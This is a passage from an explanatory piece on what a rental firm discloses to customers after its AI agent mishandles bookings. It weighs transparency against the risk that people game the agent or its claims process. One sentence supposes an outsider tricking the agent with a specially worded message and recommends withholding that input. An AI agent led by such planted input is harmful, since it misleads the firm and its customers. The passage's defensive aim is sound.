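| What happened to her own booking, and when | She can check her case and decide what to do | Very little | Her notice |
| How to claim, and what proof to send | She can get her money back | Little, if the proof is hard to fake | Her notice |
| Why the firm refused her claim | She can correct a mistake or object | Shows what a false claim would need | The reply to her, if the firm can verify the facts |
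| The amount below which nobody checks a claim | Almost none | Shows how much to ask for | Nowhere, if the firm can do without such a limit |
| A fine breakdown of all affected bookings | None | May identify other customers | Internal records |
| The exact input that misled the agent | Almost none | May let someone repeat the error | A report to the developer or investigators |

The unchecked limit is the hardest case because either publishing it or hiding it can go wrong. The rental firm expects only 9 genuine claims, so it can avoid the choice by asking everyone for the same final bill. A company with a million small claims a year probably can't check them all, and may have to accept some false ones to pay honest customers quickly.

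Explaining the cause of an error can help people game the agent, but some explanations are safe to give. From "The agent mistook your booking for a duplicate", a customer learns that she did nothing wrong, and the explanation would be hard to misuse. If somebody had tricked the agent with a specially worded message, the firm could say that an outsider had interfered but withhold the message, which others could copy.

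Operators may also use the risk of gaming as an excuse to leave out embarrassing information, such as the date they discovered an error. It is hard to see how a customer could use that date to make a false claim, so an operator that omits it is probably protecting itself.
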